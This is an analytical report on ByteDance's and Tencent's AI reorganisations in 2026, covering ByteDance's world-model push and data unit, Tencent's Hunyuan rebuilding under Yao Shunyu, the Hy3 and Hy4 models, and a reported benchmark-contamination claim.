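36Kr reported that ByteDance wanted to release at least one world model by the end of 2026 that could match Genie 3, which Google had introduced in 2025. Genie 3 generates 24 frames a second at 720p, and users can move around its worlds and type to change the weather or add objects. 字母榜 says these worlds stay consistent for several minutes, while 李 (2026), in *OpenAI、Google、腾讯已兵临城下，世界模型*, reports about one minute after an upgrade, so it is unclear how long the worlds in ByteDance's model would need to last to match Genie 3.

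In early 2026, ByteDance's world model was reportedly about 10% behind the world's best in the company's internal tests. On 7 September, Bloomberg reported, in Constantin's summary, that ByteDance was preparing a model based on Seedance that would generate interactive worlds in the cloud for users of its Pico headsets. Zhang Yiming, the company's founder, was overseeing the work, and a launch was possible as early as October. The model would produce about 20 frames a second, slightly fewer than Genie 3, with a delay of roughly 0.05 seconds. ByteDance didn't comment. Two days later, 李 quoted people familiar with the matter who called some of the rumors false, without specifying which.

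In October, ByteDance showed a world model in public at a technology show held by its Douyin group. A presenter typed a sentence to create a room seen from the height of a tiny person, flew through it on a paper plane, added a spoon and climbed along it, and drew a door that led into outer space. QbitAI, a Chinese site that covers AI, called this the model's first appearance and noted that ByteDance had not yet released it. The show is good evidence that the project in 36Kr's exclusive exists. But the demonstration was staged, so outsiders would need to try the model themselves and see how long a world stays consistent to judge whether it matches Genie 3.

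On 28 October, Google released a preview of Genie 4, which adds sound and lets users intervene in events as they unfold. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page describes it as the company's most interactive world model yet. ByteDance could therefore meet the target that 36Kr reported and still be a generation behind Google.

On 2 December ByteDance released Seedance Space, a model built on Seedance 2.5, alongside a new Pico headset. ByteDance called the model the world's first for generating immersive video and said it could make a 20-minute film at one-fifteenth of the cost of conventional filming and computer graphics (李, 2026, *字节跳动发布沉浸视频生成模型Seedance Space*). The model produces 180-degree 3D video for viewing in a headset (凤凰网科技, 2026, *字节跳动发布Seedance Space，AI生成视频从二维走向三维*). The scene surrounds viewers, but unlike Genie users, they cannot change what happens next.

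The headset also lets users create 3D scenes and small games from a single sentence, and 智东西's *13499元！字节“豆包头显”炸场* (2026) reports that Pico worked closely with Seed on this feature. Pico's business head, Li Xiaokai, described the method as "vibe coding", in which a model writes software from a plain-language request. A game made this way can be interactive without a world model generating each frame. By early December, ByteDance had demonstrated a world model and released related products, but none of this met the reported target, which was due in less than four weeks.

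### A separate unit for data

36Kr also broke the story of ByteDance's new top-level unit for AI data and security, citing several independent sources. Deng Yongyi, who also wrote the Qwen exclusive, wrote the article, which appeared after 5 August 2026. ByteDance did not respond to 36Kr's request for comment.

The unit supplies all kinds of data to all of ByteDance's foundation models. Its staff set standards, buy data, generate synthetic data, remove bad material and check quality. Adam Wang, who previously ran live streaming at TikTok, leads it. The unit ranks alongside Seed, Flow and Douyin, so the people who supply Seed's data no longer have to work in a model or product division.

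One of its predecessors was a team of about 100 people that Fu Yue, an early TikTok employee, set up in 2023. The team first served TikTok and other overseas products, then took over buying and checking data for Seed. In early June 2026, ByteDance began combining it with other data teams, including staff from Flow. 36Kr's sources said the company was still sorting out overlapping responsibilities.

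36Kr linked the investment in data to Seed's refusal to use distillation, or training a model on the output of another, usually stronger one. In late July Zhang told Seed's staff that ByteDance would "firmly reject distillation". On 5 August Liang told the whole company to accept falling behind in the short term. 36Kr's explanation is plausible, because a developer that won't train on the output of competitors' models has to find or make more training data itself.

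Cheng reports that the data organization has around 1,000 people, but also that more than 1,000 people at ByteDance evaluated data for Seedance alone. Both can be true only if some of the evaluators worked outside the new unit or had left that work by the time it was formed. Despite the unit's name, the article contains very little about security beyond a mention of security and compliance staff in Fu's old team.

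### Feishu and Seed's new departments

In the second half of 2026 ByteDance broke up Feishu, its workplace-software business. The product team joined Doubao's under Zhao Qi, who already ran the assistant. The marketing, sales and customer-service staff joined Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, under Tan Dai, where they could sell office software along with access to models.

ByteDance said the change was meant to coordinate the three businesses better and promised that existing Feishu products would stay the same. Caixin Global reported both statements, and its AI-generated summary credits no other outlet for the news. Whichever outlet published first, this is the best established of the 2026 changes because ByteDance confirmed it.

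Seed later divided its foundation-model work into new departments. TechNode credited the report to IT Home, a Chinese technology site, which may itself have taken it from elsewhere. The brokerage Webull carried a fuller version, an unsigned machine translation that names no original outlet. It describes four departments, whose heads all report to Wu Yonghui:

- Pretrain Data brings together the pre-training data teams for text, programming, images and speech.
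- Horizon RL combines several post-training teams and uses reinforcement learning to raise the models' basic intelligence.
- Product Posttrain-Work prepares models for business customers, including agents for office tasks.
- Product Posttrain-Chat prepares conversational models for consumers. It is the renamed applications team that Zhu Wenjia originally headed.

ByteDance was organizing people by function across model types, much as Alibaba had planned before Lin Junyang resigned from Qwen. The Work department also fits the Feishu merger, since the combined product team would need models that can do office tasks. The purpose of Pretrain Data is less obvious, because the company already had a top-level data unit serving every model. Perhaps the larger unit obtains and checks the data while Seed's department decides how to use it in training.

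Webull's version adds that Seed appointed a separate head for AI security, but doesn't give the person's name or duties. TechNode's shorter report doesn't mention the appointment. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety", so the job could involve protecting systems from attackers, preventing models from behaving dangerously, or both. A single sentence in an unsigned machine translation is weak evidence for the appointment, and it doesn't establish that this person works for Adam Wang's data and security unit.

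### How many people work at Seed

KrASIA reported in *ByteDance's Seed team loses 70 staff*, a brief from April 2026, that about 70 technical employees had left Seed over a year and that nearly 30 of them had joined Tencent to work on AI infrastructure and data systems. The brief names no source for the count and lacks the note that KrASIA puts on its adaptations of 36Kr articles, so there is no good reason to credit the number to 36Kr. The number includes only departures, and Seed may have hired more people than it lost.

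Whether 70 departures are a serious loss depends on Seed's size. Figures on 36Kr and KrASIA pages range from just over 300 people to close to 2,000, or are given only as "thousands". Seventy people would be almost a quarter of a team of 300, but only 3.5% of a division of 2,000.

Some of these figures may describe different groups or years. The figure of just over 300 could plausibly count an early team or only the core researchers. A count in the thousands might include data staff, since 36Kr reported that more than ten of them often supported each Seedance algorithm engineer. But two of the figures, nearly 1,000 and close to 2,000, come from English versions of the same 36Kr article, the March exclusive on Qwen, so at least one version must have changed the number in translation or editing.

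None of the figures is reliable enough to establish Seed's headcount or the share of its staff who left, but they all support 36Kr's broader point that Seed was much larger than Qwen's core team of just over 100 people.

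## Tencent's rebuilding of the Hunyuan team

Tencent hired nearly 30 of the people who left Seed, by KrASIA's count, but it had been slow to compete for them. The Information, an American technology site, wrote that for a couple of years the company had seemed content to watch the AI race from the sidelines.

36Kr traced the change of course to Yuanbao, Tencent's assistant app. In late 2024, people at Tencent began to worry about the app's weak growth, and in early 2025 the company transferred it to the cloud division. Yuanbao then grew rapidly, but only after Tencent added another company's model, DeepSeek's, which was what drew users to the app.

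DeepSeek publishes its weights, so Tencent could keep running the model on its own servers. But any competitor could offer the same model, and Tencent had no say in what DeepSeek would improve next. This makes 36Kr's explanation plausible, though Tencent did not restructure its model teams until December.

### The notice about "Vinces Yao"

On 17 December 2025, 36Kr published an exclusive about three new departments at Tencent: AI Infrastructure, AI Data, and Data Computing Platform. Tencent's internal notice named the new chief AI scientist only as "Vinces Yao". 36Kr identified him as Yao Shunyu, a researcher in his late twenties who had worked at OpenAI. Pandaily's *Tencent Steps Up Core AI Push* (2025) gave the same account a day later. Yao has since spoken in public as Tencent's chief AI scientist, which confirms the identification.

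As chief scientist, Yao reported to Martin Lau, Tencent's president. He also took charge of the large language model department and the AI Infrastructure department, which built the systems for training the models. In those jobs he reported to Lu Shan, who runs the Technology and Engineering Group. A Hunyuan researcher later told 36Kr that Yao had repeatedly pressed senior executives for more computing power.

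The exclusive also covered Tencent's pay offers to AI researchers. 36Kr cited The Information on the company's recruitment from ByteDance, so its article does not independently confirm that report. In September 2025, Tencent denied a rumor about Yao's own pay. GMT8 Press' *Tencent denies rumors* (2025) gave the supposed salary as "100 million" in the headline, without a currency, and as a "million-dollar salary" in the text.

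36Kr's own reporters say that Yao joined Tencent in September 2025, but an outside article that 36Kr republished says December. ZFinance's *独家｜腾讯混元多模态迎来新负责人，OpenAI田永龙将加盟* (2026) also gives September, while the *21st Century Business Herald* gives December. Most likely, Yao moved in September and Tencent announced his posts in December. The salary rumor fits this, since in September people were already talking about a move.

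### The end of AI Lab and the engineers from Seed

Tencent next closed AI Lab, the research unit it had founded in 2016. An internal notice of 20 March 2026 said only the lab's center for working with universities would remain, according to Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026). Some of the staff moved to Yao's language-model team, and Jiang Jie, the vice president who had overseen the lab, lost that responsibility. The head of the multimodal department, which worked on images and video, was to report to Lu Shan, so at this point Yao ran Tencent's language models but not all of Hunyuan.

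Four days later, 36Kr published an exclusive on engineers Tencent had hired from Seed. Tencent did not respond to 36Kr's questions. 36Kr later reported that the recruits included people from Seed's infrastructure and post-training teams.

Infrastructure engineers are valuable because a large training run spreads the work over many chips, which must constantly exchange results. A single failure can hold up the rest, and idle chips are expensive. Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because the system must also generate huge numbers of answers, score them, and feed the scores back into training. People who have run such systems at ByteDance's scale know many of the ways they fail.

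Tencent rebuilt its systems for pre-training and reinforcement learning in February 2026, according to Huang (2026) in *Tencent Hy3 Preview Launches, Report Card Released After Yao Shunyu's Join*, a report for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. This supports 36Kr's account of what Tencent needed. But anyone who arrived around the time of 36Kr's exclusive would have had little influence on the next model, Hy3 preview. Its training had started at the end of January, and Tencent released it on 23 April.

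### Hy3 preview against Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao

36Kr's coverage included a forecast that the April model would aim to catch up with Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao among medium-sized models. The model, Hy3 preview, was roughly the expected size, with 295 billion parameters, of which it uses 21 billion for each token. Tencent told Huang that about 300 billion was the best balance of ability and cost, and that doubling the investment beyond that often improved results by only single-digit percentages. Artificial Analysis' *Hy3-preview* page classes every open-weight model above 150 billion parameters as "large", but Hy3 preview is much smaller than Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which has more than a trillion.

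In a table of pre-trained models in Tencent's *Hy3 preview* documentation, Hy3 preview scores higher than DeepSeek-V3 on 16 of 20 tests, with less than half as many parameters. The largest gap is on MATH, a set of competition problems, where Hy3 preview scored 76.28 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.37. However, DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024, so beating it in April 2026 does not show that Tencent had caught up with DeepSeek. The table includes no Qwen or Doubao model.

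Hy3 preview compared less well with Qwen. It scored 41.9 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, according to Dataconomy's *Hy3-preview (Reasoning)* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, also released that month, scored 45.8, according to Design for Online's *Qwen* (2026). The Qwen model has less than a tenth as many parameters in total, but it uses all 27 billion for every token, so the two models need similar amounts of computation to write an answer. They tied at 36.5 on the coding index.

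Tencent therefore had not caught up with Qwen in April, even though this comparison used one of Alibaba's smaller models. The results show that a few months of rebuilding had produced a competitive model but not a leading one. They don't show whether Tencent had caught up with Doubao, and they don't disprove the forecast, which was about Tencent's aim.

Tencent also reported that Hy3 preview won 55% to 56% of blind comparisons by internal users, only slightly more than half. Huang's article doesn't name the model it was compared with.

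### Test questions in the training data

A syndicated article on 36Kr's site, citing LatePost, made the more damaging claim that Hunyuan's training data had included material related to benchmark tests. Neither 36Kr's newsroom nor the article's author did the original reporting, so the claim depends on LatePost's sources.

A benchmark measures ability only if its questions are new to the model. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and a model can solve 60% of questions it has never seen. If the model was trained on 50 of the test questions and reproduces all their answers correctly, it will get those 50 right and about 90 of the other 150. Its score rises from 60% to 70%, but it is no better at solving problems. Training on close variations of the questions can have a similar, usually weaker, effect.

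This can be deliberate, or it can happen by accident when developers collect web text that includes test questions people have posted. LatePost's claim, as the syndicated article relayed it, doesn't establish which happened at Tencent or how much any score rose.

According to GMT8 Press (2026), Dowson Tong, who heads Tencent's cloud division, said on 5 June that much of the data the company had previously trained on was not of high quality. Low-quality data could mean duplicates, errors or badly written text, so this was a broader admission and not one about benchmarks. Tencent also said in February that it would move away from public leaderboards that developers can game. It would have good reason to do so whether or not its own teams had been gaming them.

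Independent testing can't settle this either. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Tencent reported a score of 87.2% for Hy3 preview, and Artificial Analysis measured 86.7%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 30% and 27.8%. The agreement suggests that Tencent ran these tests fairly. But if a model had seen the questions during training, an outside tester using the same questions would get the same inflated score. Only new or private questions would show whether this had happened. Tencent built more than 50 tests of its own, which are less likely to have leaked, but the company is then grading its own model.

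### Hy3 and Hy4

Tencent released the finished version of Hy3 on 6 July. The model is the same size as the preview, but Tencent put more effort into post-training, using feedback from more than 50 products. In an announcement quoted in *tencent/Hy3* (Willison, 2026), the company said that Hy3 outperformed models of similar size and rivaled leading open models two to five times larger. Tencent also switched to the Apache 2.0 license, so other companies could use Hy3 more freely than the preview, whose license restricted commercial use.

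LatePost reported that in late May, during the last weeks of development, a batch of data caused problems that directly affected the model's performance. One of its sources said that Yao had threatened to remove the people responsible if they repeated the mistake. 36Kr retold the story, crediting LatePost.

Hy4 was a much larger model. Tencent released a preview on 28 August with 770 billion parameters, about 49 billion of them active for each request, and warned that it could think for too long and check its answers too often, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent releases new open-source AI model for coding, research tasks* (2026). The full Hy4 and a cheaper version, Hy4 flash, followed in November.

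On 21 November Yao and the Hunyuan team answered questions on Reddit for two hours. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reports that they conceded Hy4 still overthought, its writing needed work, and post-training had the most room for improvement. They expected the next model to be much bigger, which suggests that the 300-billion balance Tencent had described in April was a choice for that stage of the rebuilding.

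Some users asked why the team had not published Hy4's results on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems. The team replied that models now scored too high on these older tests for the results to distinguish the best ones, and that it preferred newer tests such as Agents' Last Exam. The argument is reasonable, but Tencent had published Hy3 preview's scores on both tests only seven months earlier. Without Hy4's scores, it is harder to measure Hunyuan's progress under Yao.

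### Han Hu's resignation and the merger

In July 2026 Zhou Xinyu reported for 36Kr that Han Hu, who led Hunyuan's research on multimodal understanding, had resigned. Hu had come from Microsoft Research Asia in early 2025 and worked on models that interpret images and video. After an earlier reshuffle he moved into the language-model department and reported to Yao. 36Kr expected Tian Yonglong, a former OpenAI colleague of Yao's, to take over the work on vision-language models.

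In *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change*, KrASIA's English adaptation, Cheng overstates Hu's position by calling Hu the "multimodal chief" in the line under the headline, though the body of the article correctly describes Hu's narrower job. Wu and Li (2026) report in *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* that Bo Liefeng had been the head of Hunyuan's multimodal department. They also confirm that Tian joined in early July and reports to Yao, and add that Zhong Zhao, who led the work on generating images and video from text, left around the same time.

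36Kr's sources gave commercial and technical reasons for Tencent to put less into image understanding. A Yuanbao product manager said that nobody would pay for image recognition because so many free tools could do it, but that people would pay for help with documents, presentations and research reports. A multimodal researcher said that recognition was already fairly accurate and that the hard part, reasoning about what an image means, depended on better language models. Tencent also had less to spend than some competitors. Its capital expenditure was 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, against 126 billion yuan for Alibaba in the fiscal year to March 2026, though these totals cover more than AI.

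KrASIA's version presents Hu's departure as part of an apparent shift away from multimodal understanding, perhaps toward world models. The merger of Hunyuan's language and multimodal departments, which 36Kr's coverage also mentioned, makes it more likely that Tencent was putting multimodal research under Yao's control, whatever it decided about particular projects. Caixin's *Tencent Folds Multimodal, LLM Teams Into New AI Unit* (2026) confirmed on 24 July that a new foundation model department under Yao had absorbed both departments. Yicai Global (2026) reported that Hunyuan had announced the merger the day before and that one of its aims was to explore models that handle every type of data. Tencent was also replacing Hu with a specialist in vision-language models.

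KrASIA's article still describes Yao as head of the language-model department, although it converts currencies at rates from 27 July, several days after the merger. By then he also ran the multimodal teams, including the one that had reported to Lu Shan in March.

Yao took over a weak multimodal business. Wu and Li noted that, as of mid-August, Tencent had not released an image or video model since HunyuanVideo-1.5 in November 2025. Unlike models from ByteDance, Alibaba and Kling AI, that model could not generate a video and matching sound in a single step.
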